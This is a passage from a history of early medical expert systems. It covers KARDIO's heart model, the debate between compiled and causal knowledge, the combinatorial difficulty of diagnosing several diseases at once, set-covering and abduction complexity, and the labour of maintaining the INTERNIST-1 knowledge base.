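Ivan Bratko, Igor Mozetič and Nada Lavrač, working with cardiologists in Ljubljana, built a model of the heart that they could run for every disorder it contained. Their program, KARDIO, diagnosed arrhythmias, which are disturbances of the heart's rhythm, from a description of the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG). An ECG records the heart's electrical activity from the skin. Someone had to read the ECG and describe it to KARDIO in words, such as a regular rhythm of 100 to 250 beats a minute.

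Patients often have several rhythm disorders at once. Medical books described the ECG of each single disorder but not of the complicated combinations, and no simple rule existed for working out a combination from its parts. The argument for mechanisms predicts this difficulty. The group therefore wrote down how the heart's electrical system works and used a computer to derive the combinations.

The model had parts that generated impulses, conducted them, combined them, and translated them into features of the ECG. Seven variables described the state of the heart. In a healthy heart, for example, the natural pacemaker generates the impulses, the other possible sources are quiet, and the pathways to the lower chambers conduct normally. To represent a combined disorder, the program changed two or more of these variables and followed the impulses through the heart.

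The first version contained 25 single disorders and 587 arrhythmias, counting combinations. In *KARDIO-E*, Lavrač, Bratko and colleagues (1985) reported a test in which three cardiologists compared its diagnoses with their own on 36 patients' ECGs. The test exposed several gaps, so the group corrected the model, added five single disorders and generated the knowledge base again. The new model allowed 79,380 combinations of states in theory. Removing those that were physiologically impossible or of no medical interest left 2,419 arrhythmias, which produced 140,966 ECG descriptions, too many for anyone to have written by hand.

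Two cardiologists on the project estimated that the new version could identify about 95% of the rhythm disturbances in unselected people, such as those having a routine check-up, and 75% of those in patients whom family doctors had referred to a specialist. These figures are opinions about coverage, not trial results.

#### From a model to rules

In *Diagnostic Efficiency of Deep and Surface Knowledge in KARDIO*, Mozetič described how the group turned the model into diagnostic rules. They ran it on every permitted disorder and stored the results in a table, which took up more than five megabytes, a lot at the time. A learning program then looked for the shortest rules that would still separate the entries correctly. This took 40 hours of computing and reduced the storage needed about thirtyfold.

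Each rule goes from one feature of the ECG to the states of the heart that could produce it. The part of the trace called the QRS complex comes from the activation of the lower chambers. If it looks normal, one rule concludes that:

- The lower chambers are not generating a rhythm of their own.
- The branches that carry impulses through them are conducting normally.
- The patient does not have Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which impulses take an abnormal shortcut from the upper to the lower chambers.

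The program applied a rule for each feature and kept only the heart states that all the rules allowed. In one example, it found two possible diagnoses. Both included a fast rhythm from the upper chambers and extra beats from the junction between the upper and lower chambers, but the second also included Lown-Ganong-Levine syndrome, in which impulses reach the lower chambers too soon. Mozetič pointed out that a doctor needs to know about both because the second is potentially more dangerous.

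In 1990 Mozetič compared four ways of storing the same knowledge, using a smaller version of the model that covered 943 arrhythmias. The times are averages for finding every possible diagnosis for an ECG description, across all 3,096 descriptions that this version could produce.

| Form of the knowledge | Size (kilobytes) | Time per ECG (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 15 | 50.35 |
| Model at four levels of detail | 45 | 2.67 |
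| Complete table | 750 | 0.22 |
| Compressed rules | 25 | 0.55 |

The model took about 0.06 seconds to predict an ECG from a disorder. Diagnosis required the reverse, finding the disorders that could explain a given ECG. The fastest method Mozetič found with the detailed model was to simulate all 943 disorders and keep those that matched. Working backwards from the ECG was slower, at 66 seconds, because many different pairs of impulses could have produced the combined impulse at each point where two met, and the program often ruled out a wrong pair only much later.

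The four-level model avoided most of this work. Its simplest level represented the heart as a single source of impulses that was too slow, normal or too fast. If the ECG showed a fast heartbeat, the program considered only the fast rhythms at the next level. ABEL also used several levels, but it repeatedly had to return to the most detailed one because of small discrepancies. KARDIO only had to check the remaining candidates at its detailed level, because the coarse diagnosis had already ruled out the others.

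The compressed rules were about 90 times faster than the detailed model and took up less than twice the space. A wait of fifty seconds for one ECG would be tolerable, but the time grows with the number of disorders. At the same rate, the full version's 2,419 arrhythmias would take about two minutes, and a broad field with many interacting organs would take far longer.

### Do diagnostic programs need the mechanism?

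KARDIO's rules are compiled knowledge. They give the diagnostic consequences of a mechanism directly, so the program doesn't have to consult the mechanism during a diagnosis. Researchers disagreed about how far compiled knowledge could replace a causal model, which they often called deep knowledge.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University was the main advocate of compiled knowledge. In *Deep Versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1982) argued that a well-organised compiled structure could be enough for diagnosis. In this view, existing programs were weak because of how they organised their knowledge, and adding physiology was not the only way to improve them.

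The Ohio State program MDX shows the kind of organisation they had in mind. Chandrasekaran's *Towards a Taxonomy of Problem Solving Types* describes it as a hierarchy of specialists, each with its own rules for accepting or rejecting one diagnosis. For example, the liver specialist checks whether the patient has a liver disease. If so, it passes the case to specialists in hepatitis and other liver conditions; otherwise, the program skips them all.

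A separate part of the program dealt with the patient's records. Suppose a hepatitis rule depends on whether the patient has had an anaesthetic, but the record lists only major surgery. The records program infers that an anaesthetic was likely. MDX can then apply the rule without a model of the liver or of how anaesthetics damage it.

Causal models were still useful in this scheme. Chandrasekaran, Stickler and Smith, in *Structure of Medical Knowledge and Deep Reasoning*, explained that a program needs a causal model when some of its compiled knowledge is missing. For example, that knowledge may not include which test would separate two remaining diagnoses. The program can then use the model to work out what should follow from each disease. A model can also supply the compiled knowledge in the first place. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *Distributed Knowledge Base Systems for Diagnosis and Information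 Retrieval*, reported a program that turned a description of how a household buzzer works into a diagnostic program for it.

Randall Davis of MIT objected to this use of models. *In Defense of Compilation* (Keller, 1990) summarises his argument before answering it. Compiling a complete set of diagnostic rules requires working out every possible outcome in advance, which Davis thought feasible only for trivial devices. If the rules are incomplete, the program still needs the model, so compiling achieves little. Davis also argued that speed depends mainly on how detailed a model is, not on whether it is written as rules, so he thought it better to make simpler models.

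Keller, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, replied that a program can use fast rules for the cases they cover and return to the model for the rest. Keller also pointed out that compilation can leave out details that take a lot of computing and add little accuracy, which is close to what Davis recommended.

KARDIO is a good test of these claims because the same group built both the model and the rules. It counts against Davis's view that complete compilation works only for trivial devices, since a heart model with 2,419 arrhythmias is not trivial. The speed comparison partly supports Davis, because simplifying the model made diagnosis 19 times faster. But the compressed rules were another five times faster, and the four-level model needed some entries from the table to fill gaps in its simpler levels.

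The builders could still fail to foresee a case. KARDIO's table was complete only for disorders that the model could represent, and the builders decided which combinations to leave out. Mozetič explained in 1983 that some of the omitted combinations can occur in patients but do not show on an ordinary ECG, and that physicians never consider them. The model also excluded mechanical problems, such as the damage from a heart attack. The rules came from the model, so they had the same omissions. The 36-case test revealed some gaps in the first version, but only because cardiologists compared the program's diagnoses with their own.

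The size of the table also shows how quickly compilation becomes harder. The version that Mozetič used for the speed test had 29 single disorders, and the full KARDIO had 30. But the full version allowed more combinations of disorders and described an ECG with up to 19 features instead of 10. Its table had 140,966 entries, about 27 times as many as the smaller version's 5,240.

Compilation would be much harder in ABEL's field, because its diseases vary in severity. Ten conditions with only five grades of severity each produce nearly 10 million combinations (5¹⁰). Compilation suits an organ with a few parts and a few distinct states, and a causal model is also easiest to build for such an organ.

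The comparison supports Chandrasekaran and Mittal's position fairly well, since KARDIO diagnosed using only its rules, but its builders could not have written those rules without the model. When they found errors, they corrected the model and generated the knowledge base again, which is much easier than finding every affected rule by hand. The model was also better for explanation. Some of the compressed rules had a clear medical meaning, but Mozetič admitted that many were too complex to understand easily.

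### How much physiology doctors use

If experienced doctors seldom think about physiology in routine cases, compiled knowledge may be enough for most of a program's work too. Psychologists tested the premise by asking doctors to explain written cases.

Vimla Patel and Guy Groen of McGill University asked seven cardiologists to diagnose a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves, and to explain the physiology behind it. Those who made the right diagnosis reasoned forwards, from the findings to the disease, using causal rules they already knew. Those who made a wrong diagnosis also reasoned backwards, starting with a broad hypothesis and trying to account for the findings.

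Patel, Arocha and Groen then compared cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons on cases inside and outside their own fields. The doctors interpreted each case through the part that was familiar to them, and reasoned forwards about that part. They either ignored the unfamiliar or uncertain parts or reasoned backwards to explain them.

Both studies fit the idea that experts have ready-made rules for familiar problems and need slower reasoning for the rest. They do not show that the experts had stopped using physiology, because many of the rules were causal. A cardiologist who links an infected valve directly to a fever may have compiled the mechanism into a rule, as KARDIO's builders did, or may never have thought about the mechanism in detail.

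Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen, in the Netherlands, tried to separate these possibilities. They asked medical students at different stages and experienced doctors to think aloud while diagnosing a case. The experienced doctors mentioned less biomedical knowledge than the advanced students did. In a further experiment, they also asked participants to explain the case afterwards, and the experienced doctors could describe the mechanism in depth. Schmidt and Boshuizen concluded that experts still knew the physiology but had packed it into broader clinical concepts, which they could unpack when necessary.

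The explanation is plausible, but a doctor asked for the physiology afterwards may reconstruct it then. The result shows that the doctor had the knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the doctor used it, even in packed form, to reach the diagnosis. Thinking aloud can miss knowledge that the doctor did use, because people do not report everything they think, as Kuipers and Kassirer recognised.

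Other experiments found that biomedical knowledge interfered with diagnosis when people lacked a sound classification of diseases, but helped when they had one. These results support Chandrasekaran's emphasis on organisation. A student who can explain how a failing heart causes breathlessness may still not know which other diseases to consider.

Nicole Woods, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman later tested the value of mechanisms more directly. They taught students to recognise several diseases, explaining to some how each disease caused its symptoms and giving others only the symptoms. Both groups did about equally well at first, but after a week the students who had learned the mechanisms diagnosed more accurately. The explanations seem to have helped them remember which symptoms belonged together. A program doesn't forget its disease profiles, so it would not benefit in this way.

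## Searching for combinations of diseases

Causal programs may have stayed small because a broad field of medicine has too many possible explanations to search. Five hundred diseases can form 20,708,500 sets of three, even before considering how each disease produced its findings. In a small sample network that Pople drew, nine causal pathways led from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) to pallor. If each disease in a set of three could act through nine pathways, a program would have about 15 billion explanations to compare.

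### Pople's first program

The Pittsburgh group ran into this problem at the start. Jack Myers had a photographic memory and was known as the doctor to consult about baffling cases. Pople had Myers think aloud while solving such cases and built a network of causes from Myers's knowledge of physiology. Miller recalled that the resulting program reasoned from first principles, and that the group dropped it after about a year.

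The search's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Suppose that every abnormal state has three possible causes and that diseases lie five links away from their findings. One finding then has 243 (3⁵) possible causal chains behind it, two findings have 59,049 pairs of chains, and four have about 3.5 billion combinations. Adding physiological detail makes the chains longer. Pople thought the distance could be a dozen links or more in a fuller network, and at twelve links a single finding would have 531,441 chains.

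The program also looked for a single explanation for all of a patient's findings. If the patient had two unrelated diseases, or one finding that no disease explained, no such explanation existed and the search did not converge. Such patients were common among the hard cases the program was meant for.

At Myers's suggestion, the group turned to the more empirical approach that became INTERNIST-1. Pople confirmed that they deliberately left most of the physiology out of the system's knowledge base because a detailed causal network was so difficult to search.

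### Diagnosis as an ill-structured problem

Pople borrowed the idea of an ill-structured problem from Herbert Simon, who had taught him at Carnegie Mellon University. A well-structured problem has a definite set of possible answers and a test for the right one. Designing a house is ill-structured because it has neither. The architect's early choices, such as the floor area and the style, create smaller, well-structured problems, such as choosing a heating system.

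Pople argued that diagnosis works much the same way. A doctor who knows that a patient has one of four liver diseases has a well-structured problem, and existing programs handled such problems well. Doctors mostly need help when they don't know which list of diseases to choose from, or whether the findings belong to one illness or several. They then make a provisional assumption and work within it. An architect can do this safely because many different houses would be acceptable, but a doctor's wrong assumption can lead to the wrong diagnosis. A program that makes such assumptions must therefore be able to undo them.

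### How CADUCEUS would combine explanations

CADUCEUS, the planned successor to INTERNIST-1, was meant to build composite hypotheses, which are proposed diagnoses of several diseases that together explain the findings. Its design included a detailed causal network and classified diseases in several ways, by organ and by type of cause. Unlike in INTERNIST-1, a disease could appear in more than one category.

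Some findings establish a category or a state without identifying the disease. An enlarged liver, for example, shows that the liver or bile ducts are involved. CADUCEUS would collect such partial conclusions and join them using a set of operators. The main ones were:

| Relation between two partial conclusions | Result of joining them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One is a special case of the other | The special case | Liver disease and scarring of the liver give scarring of the liver |
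| Their categories overlap | The diseases in both | Viral infection and liver inflammation give viral hepatitis or infectious mononucleosis |
| One can cause the other | The cause, which still needs explaining | Portal hypertension and bleeding from varices give portal hypertension |
| They have possible causes in common | The shared causes | Jaundice and pallor give haemolytic anaemia, in which red blood cells break down too fast |

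Pople followed these operators through the case of a patient with jaundice, pallor, vomited blood and swollen veins around the navel:

1. Jaundice and pallor have haemolytic anaemia as a shared cause, so the program proposes it for both.
2. The vomited blood establishes bleeding in the upper gut, but nothing yet connects this with the other findings.
3. The veins around the navel establish portal hypertension. Scarring of the liver can cause both portal hypertension and jaundice, and portal hypertension can cause the bleeding. Liver disease now explains three of the four findings.
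4. Liver disease could also explain the pallor, either because the bleeding has sent the patient into shock or because an overactive spleen is destroying blood cells. The program misses this, because it moves one link at a time and nobody has established shock or an overactive spleen.

A physician might well suspect the connection in step 4. An operator that jumped two links would find it, but more detailed networks would need jumps of three or four links. Pople's solution was the planning link, a shortcut from each finding or state to every category that contains a possible cause. Pallor, jaundice, bleeding and portal hypertension all have shortcuts to liver disease, so the program can detect in one step that liver disease might explain all four. It then checks this explanation by tracing the detailed pathways.

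If a doctor looks into the patient's esophagus and finds no varices, CADUCEUS drops every hypothesis in which varices caused the bleeding. It returns to one in which the bleeding has a separate cause, perhaps an ulcer.

The shortcuts made it easy to detect possible combinations but did not reduce their number. Pople estimated that ten partial conclusions could combine in about ten million ways, and twenty in more than a trillion. CADUCEUS would therefore examine the simplest hypotheses first, meaning those that grouped the findings into the fewest separate problems. It is unknown whether this would have been fast enough for 500 diseases, because an example with four findings is too small to test speed and the group never filled CADUCEUS with the knowledge it needed.

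### The smallest set of diseases

Other researchers simplified the problem until they could state it exactly. Reggia, Nau and Wang (1983), in *A New Inference Method for Frame-Based Expert Systems*, based their method on set covering, a standard problem in mathematics. Their model has a set of diseases *D*, a set of findings *M*, a relation *C* that records which disease can cause which finding, and the patient's own findings *M*⁺. A set of diseases *E* covers the patient's findings if each of them has at least one possible cause in *E*:

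$$\text{for every } m \in M^+ \text{ there is a } d \in E \text{ with } (d, m) \in C$$

Reggia and his colleagues at first accepted only the covers with the fewest diseases. Suppose a patient has jaundice, pallor, vomited blood and fever, and the knowledge base contains four diseases:

| Disease | Jaundice | Pallor | Vomited blood | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
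| Haemolytic anaemia | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Stomach ulcer | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pneumonia | – | – | – | Yes |

Only pneumonia explains the fever, so every cover includes it. Cirrhosis explains the other three findings, so pneumonia and cirrhosis form the smallest cover. Without cirrhosis, the patient must have haemolytic anaemia to explain the jaundice and an ulcer to explain the vomited blood. These two diseases and pneumonia also form a cover, and none of the three can be removed. Each of the other three covers contains a disease that the program could remove.

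Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, objected to rejecting the three-disease answer just because it is longer. Two common diseases can be a better explanation than one rare disease. If two unrelated diseases each affect 1 person in 50, about 1 in 2,500 has both, which is four times as many as have a disease that affects 1 in 10,000. Reiter therefore kept every cover that had no superfluous disease, and reported that Reggia's group had independently reached the same view. Peng and Reggia, in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, compared several definitions of simplicity and identified when each one is suitable.

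### Faults in a circuit

Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a theory of diagnosis that applied equally to patients and machines. His theory starts from a description of how a system behaves when every part works. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one part must be faulty.

Reiter's main example was a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1 it should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it gives 1 and 0. The sum digit depends on gates X1 and X2, so one of these must be faulty. The wrong carry digit means that X1, A2 or O1 must be faulty. Reiter called each of these groups a conflict set. A diagnosis is a set of parts that includes at least one member of every conflict set and has no superfluous member. Here there are three:

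- X1 alone
- X2 and A2
- X2 and O1

Covering fits the same scheme. Each finding contradicts the assumption that the patient has none of the diseases. The finding's possible causes form a conflict set, because the patient must have at least one of them. In the medical example, the conflict set for jaundice contains cirrhosis and haemolytic anaemia.

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently arrived at the same account. Their program, the General Diagnostic Engine, also calculated the probability of each diagnosis and used it to choose the next measurement. They noted that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of simultaneous faults. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), a review of methods for computing diagnoses, still uses the definition. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that Reiter's original algorithm could miss some diagnoses,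 so it needed a repair.

Several faults at once also make it harder to narrow down the candidates. If only one part is faulty, a measurement can only eliminate candidates. Reiter proved that when several parts may be faulty, a measurement can also create new diagnoses, each a combination of faults. A program therefore cannot list all the candidates at the start and then only eliminate them.

### What covering leaves out

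The covering model is much simpler than CADUCEUS or ABEL. Szolovits and Pauker pointed out that it treats diseases as unrelated to one another, and findings too. It also treats a finding that a doctor has ruled out the same as one that nobody has checked. If the patient with jaundice has a normal liver biopsy, for example, cirrhosis still covers the same findings as before. In *Probabilistic Evaluation of Candidates and Symptom Clusterings for Multidisorder Diagnosis*, Thomas Wu of MIT derived a probability formula that distinguishes the two.

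The model also leaves out severity and allows diseases only to add findings, so it cannot represent a patient whose potassium is normal because diarrhoea lowers it and kidney failure raises it.

### Which explanations are hard to find

Abduction is reasoning from observations to an explanation. In *Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis*, Finin and Morris (1989) stressed that it needs rules that run from cause to effect. A mechanic's rule that a knocking engine means bad timing is useful for diagnosis, but a program that used it for abduction would explain the bad timing by the knocking.

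Tom Bylander and colleagues at Ohio State University worked out which features make abduction hard. They assumed a fixed list of possible diseases and required an explanation to account for all the findings without including any unnecessary disease. Several versions of this problem are NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

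| Task | Assumption about the diseases | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Find any one explanation | Each disease only adds findings | Easy |
| Find any one explanation | Some diseases cannot occur together | NP-hard |
| Find any one explanation | One disease can cancel another's findings | NP-hard |
| Find the most plausible explanation | Each disease only adds findings | NP-hard in general |

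In the easy case, a program can start with all 500 diseases and try removing each in turn, putting it back only if the remaining diseases no longer cover the findings. After 500 checks, no superfluous disease remains. This works because removing a disease can never explain an additional finding.

The procedure fails when one disease can cancel another's effects, since removing kidney failure from a hypothesis may change the predicted potassium from normal to low. A program can no longer ignore diseases that cause none of the patient's abnormal findings, because one of them may be canceling an abnormality that another disease would otherwise cause. The main argument for causal models was that they could handle diseases that offset each other, but doing so rules out the shortcut that makes the simple problem easy.

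In *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard*, Nordh and Zanuttini (2005) reached a similarly discouraging result for knowledge written as logical rules. Among the rule languages they classified, the only ones that always allow a fast method can express little more than that two facts are the same or opposite.

These are worst-case results, and a particular field may avoid the worst case. The Ohio State program RED-2 identified antibodies in a patient's blood from 54 detailed hypotheses, which form about 18 quadrillion (2⁵⁴) combinations. According to *Abduction by Classification and Assembly*, RED-2 could still find the best combination efficiently, given modest assumptions about the field. *Computational Complexity of Hypothesis Assembly* (Allemang, Tanner and colleagues, 1987) used the same antibody problem to analyse what makes assembling an explanation difficult.

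### Grouping the findings first

Wu (1990), in *Efficient Diagnosis of Multiple Disorders Based on a Symptom Clustering Approach*, found a much faster way to solve the covering problem. The program divides the findings into groups that might each have a single cause, instead of building up sets of diseases one at a time. If there are three groups with ten possible causes each, it stores 30 names rather than 1,000 combinations. It can also reject a bad grouping, and all the combinations that depend on it, in one step.

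Wu tested the method on the INTERNIST knowledge base, which had grown to 600 diseases and 4,300 findings. He generated ten artificial cases by drawing 7 to 12 findings at random from the profile of prerenal azotaemia, a build-up of waste products that occurs when too little blood reaches the kidneys. There were 147 diseases that could cause at least one of the findings in that profile. Each case had between 27 and 39,101 explanations that included no superfluous disease, and Wu's method summarised them in 3 to 10 groupings.

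He ran each case ten times, entering the findings in a different order each time, and stopped any run of the older method after 27.8 hours. The older method reached that limit in 19 of the 100 runs, including all ten for the hardest case. Wu's method took an average of 161 seconds to solve the cases in those unfinished runs, so it was at least 600 times faster on them. Its advantage shrank somewhat as the problems became harder.

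The test shows a large speedup on a real knowledge base, but it does not show that the method could diagnose difficult patients. Every case came from one disease, which alone explained all the findings. The older method spent its 27.8 hours listing alternative explanations with up to five diseases. A program searching only for the smallest explanation could have stopped after checking single diseases.

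### Would faster computers have been enough?

For plain covering, faster computers would have removed much of the problem. The table gives the time needed to check every set of a given size drawn from 500 diseases.

| Diseases in the set | Number of sets | At a million checks a second | At a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 million | 21 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 | 2.6 billion | 43 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
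| 5 | 255 billion | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 6 | 21 trillion | 8 months | 6 hours |
| 7 | 1,486 trillion | 47 years | 17 days |

Search time grows so quickly with the number of diseases considered together that a computer a thousand times faster can handle only one or two more in about the same time. But the cases in the 1982 evaluation of INTERNIST-1 averaged between two and three major diagnoses. If a program never needs to consider more than five diseases at once, NP-hardness matters little in practice, because it concerns problems that can grow without limit. NP-hard problems can also have good practical methods. Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt, in *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction*, note that fast solvers exist for Boolean satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, although theorists know comparatively little about abduction beyond the classic hardness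 results.

Causal models need more computation because they predict the effects of each combination from physiology instead of looking them up in a table. In 1990, KARDIO's heart model took about 0.06 seconds to predict an electrocardiogram. At that speed, checking 20.7 million sets of three diseases would take two weeks. With five grades of severity for each disease, it would take nearly five years. ABEL would also have been slowed by switching to its most detailed level at every unexpected finding. A machine a thousand times faster would cut the five years to 43 hours, and computers have improved by far more than that since 1990.

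The difficulty of searching through combinations of diseases explains well why causal programs were hard to scale in the 1970s and 1980s. It ended Pople's first program, and ABEL ran into memory limits because of the same growth in the number of possible explanations for a patient's illness. It is a weak explanation for the absence of broad causal programs in later decades, when computing had become affordable but nobody had a model of the whole body.

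A faster search also does not help a program choose among the explanations it finds. In Wu's hardest case, 39,101 sets of diseases accounted for all the findings, and a doctor could not use such a list without knowing which sets were likely.

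## The labour and the gaps in medical knowledge

Before a program can search for causes, someone has to write them down. The Pittsburgh group's experience with INTERNIST-1 gives a good idea of the labour involved, although the program's disease profiles contained much simpler knowledge than a causal model does. Recording mechanisms would have taken far more work. For many diseases nobody knew the mechanism, and even a well-understood one could depend on quantities that doctors could not measure.

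### How the Pittsburgh group made a disease profile

Builders of expert systems usually interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. Jack Myers relied on published evidence instead. A finding could enter a profile only if two separate groups of researchers had reported it in patients they had seen themselves.

Miller described how a contributor, usually a medical student, a resident or a faculty member, made a profile:

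1. The contributor chose a disease, read the textbook accounts, and then read 50 to 250 journal articles.
2. The contributor listed every finding that met the two-group rule, using the program's existing terms where possible, and worked out how often each one occurred.
3. Where the articles disagreed or left gaps, the contributor consulted specialists.
4. Myers led a seminar in which the group compared the draft with similar profiles, looked for omissions and settled the numbers.

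The reading took two to four weeks of full-time work. The resulting disease description had 85 findings on average (range 25 to 250) and links to eight to ten other diseases.

Myers then tested the profile on a textbook case of the disease and on harder published cases. When the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, he looked for a gap in the knowledge base and filled it only if the literature supported the change. Over two decades the group analysed about 2,000 cases in this way.

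Writing 500 profiles at two to four weeks each would take one person 20 to 40 years. The group had put in only about 15 person-years by 1982, or a week and a half per profile. Either the early profiles were quicker to write, or the total left out some of the volunteers' reading. Miller put the total at about 50 person-years by 2010, including upkeep. That fits the stated rate better, since the roughly 600 diseases in the knowledge base by 1990 would need 24 to 48 person-years.

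### Why CADUCEUS stalled

The 1982 evaluation had shown that INTERNIST-1 could not properly represent time, anatomy or severity. Pople designed CADUCEUS to handle these as well as causes, but Myers had to find the extra information its knowledge base would need.

Miller recalled that the medical literature was a poor source. Papers differed greatly in how they described the findings of an illness. They shared no common methods for recording its time course or severity, and few published series of patients tried to record either.

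Suppose a paper on a bowel infection reports that 30 of 50 patients had acidosis. That is enough for a disease profile, which records only a frequency of 3, meaning roughly half the cases. A causal link like those in ABEL would also need to specify how much fluid a patient loses, over how many days, and how far the bicarbonate falls as a result. If the researchers did not record these values for each patient, a reader cannot recover them from the paper.

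The number of frequencies would grow too. Five hundred profiles with 85 findings each have 42,500 entries, with one frequency per entry. If the builders distinguished three stages and three grades of severity for every disease, each entry would need nine frequencies, or 382,500 in all.

Myers grew frustrated with the work. When he was about 70, he said that he had already given a person-decade to the knowledge base and did not have another person-century left in his lifetime. The nine frequencies would require close to that tenfold increase in labour, though his remark was hardly a careful estimate.

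Miller and Myers turned instead to Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for personal computers that kept the profiles in their existing form.

One participant, who had chosen the other approach, gave this account some 25 years later. It is still plausible. Myers also had another reason to doubt that the work was worthwhile. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he wrote that a diagnostician considers anatomy and physiology in only a minority of problems, because in most cases this knowledge stays "subconscious". Mechanisms would therefore have helped with only some patients, but the group would have had to write them for every disease.

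Twenty people could do a hundred person-years of work in five years. That was too much for a university group that depended on one retired department chairman and on volunteers, but a large company or a government could have paid for it. The labour is therefore a better explanation for why CADUCEUS stopped than for why no better-funded group later built the same thing.

### Unknown mechanisms and unmeasured quantities

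More funding could not fill the gaps in medical knowledge itself. In INTERNIST-1, a link marked "coincident" recorded only that two diseases occur together, for reasons that nobody could state clearly. Myers gave the example of Hashimoto's thyroiditis, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, and pernicious anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells caused by poor absorption of vitamin B12. Both are autoimmune diseases, but that does not explain how a patient with one comes to have the other.

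A program based on associations can use a link whose mechanism is unknown, but the builders of a purely causal program would have to invent a mechanism first. For this reason, ABEL's design included noncausal links, and the Rutgers group let EXPERT use rules that skipped the intermediate states.

Associations were also available sooner than causal explanations, because working out how a new disease produces its effects usually takes longer than listing them. When doctors identified Legionnaires' disease after an outbreak in 1976, there were only reports of individual patients. The Pittsburgh group could still collect these into a profile, which Myers rewrote in 1980 after larger case series had appeared.

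Where doctors did know the mechanism, as Szolovits and Pauker pointed out for the circulation of the blood, a model could still need measurements that nobody could obtain in a clinic. An equation that the American physiologist Arthur Guyton used in the 1950s illustrates the difficulty. It gives the rate at which blood flows back to the heart:

$$\text{flow} = \frac{P_{\text{filling}} - P_{\text{heart}}}{R}$$

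*P*(heart) is the pressure where the large veins enter the heart, and *R* is the resistance the blood meets on the way there. *P*(filling) is the pressure that would remain throughout the blood vessels if the heart stopped and the blood settled. With a filling pressure of 7 millimetres of mercury, a pressure of 0 at the heart and a resistance of 1.4, the flow is 5 litres a minute, which is normal for an adult at rest.

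Doctors can measure the flow and the pressure at the heart by passing a thin tube into it, but they do this only in seriously ill patients. Guyton measured the filling pressure in dogs by stopping their hearts. Without the filling pressure, a doctor cannot work out the resistance either.

Suppose a patient with heart failure has a flow of 3.5 litres a minute and a pressure of 7 at the heart. Two quite different patients fit these measurements:

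| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Filling pressure | 14 | 10.5 |
| Resistance | 2 | 1 |
| Flow now (litres a minute) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Flow if the filling pressure falls by 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A drug that removes fluid lowers the filling pressure, so the doctor wants to know which column applies. The last row assumes the pressure at the heart stays the same. In practice that pressure would fall too, so the flow would drop by less, but the model would still give different predictions for the two patients.

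A program could fill the gap with average values from healthy people, but these are least likely to be right for the patients who need a detailed model of their circulation. Intensive-care doctors later found ways to estimate the filling pressure in patients on a ventilator, but these methods do not help with a patient who walks into a clinic with swollen legs.

Glaucoma largely escaped both difficulties, because ophthalmologists knew its main mechanisms and could observe the important states directly.

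### Keeping the knowledge current

Miller estimated from several decades of upkeep that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3% a year. At that rate, half the entries in a profile would still be correct after 23 to 69 years. A knowledge base with 42,500 entries would need 425 to 1,275 changes a year, or roughly 8 to 25 a week.

This work was manageable but never ended. The group reviewed the literature on each disease again every five to ten years, or sooner if something important appeared. Every two or three years it reran its textbook cases to check that recent changes had not made earlier diagnoses worse.

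Miller thought the best treatments had a half-life of only a few years. If half go out of date in five years, about 13% change each year, at least four times the rate for findings. Miller gave no figure for theories of disease, but warned that the newest ones often contradicted one another and changed quickly.

The explanation of a disease can change while its findings stay the same, as happened with stomach ulcers. In 1980 most specialists blamed ulcers mainly on too much acid. A few years later, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren in Australia reported that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was often present in the stomachs of these patients. It proved to be a cause of most ulcers. A disease profile written in 1980 would have needed new entries for tests that detect the bacterium, but its entries for pain, bleeding and anaemia would have remained correct. A causal model from the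 same year would have lacked the first step in the disease.

#### The Hepatitis Knowledge Base

Miller cited the Hepatitis Knowledge Base as a warning against putting the latest detailed theories into a program. The US National Library of Medicine developed it in the late 1970s as a computerised reference work for doctors. It contained the equivalent of about 400 pages on viral hepatitis, which the library's staff condensed from a textbook chapter, the proceedings of a symposium and about 1,200 journal articles. Each topic had a short statement of what was known, followed by the supporting evidence.

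A panel of ten specialists reviewed the text and updated it through an early computer conferencing network. To check the first version, they went through about 850 newly published articles. One new result could affect statements scattered throughout the text, as it could in any large knowledge base. The library's staff were still looking for a way to find and revise all the affected statements with little human effort.

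In October 1981 scientific advisers to the National Library of Medicine recommended that its research programme study how to represent medical knowledge "rather than building new databases". The programme shrank sharply after the death of Martin Epstein, who directed the library's medical computer science research. In its report for 1983, the library gave his death as the reason and did not blame the pace of hepatitis research. That year its staff were still using the hepatitis text to test a system that answered questions in ordinary English. For 85 to 95% of the questions, the first few paragraphs the system displayed contained the needed information.

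The project is therefore weaker evidence than Miller suggested. Fast-changing theories were not the only reason it failed, and it was a text for people to read, not a causal model. But it gives some idea of how much work expert review takes. Ten specialists maintained the text on one group of infections, and internal medicine has several hundred diseases.

### Why new entries disturbed old ones

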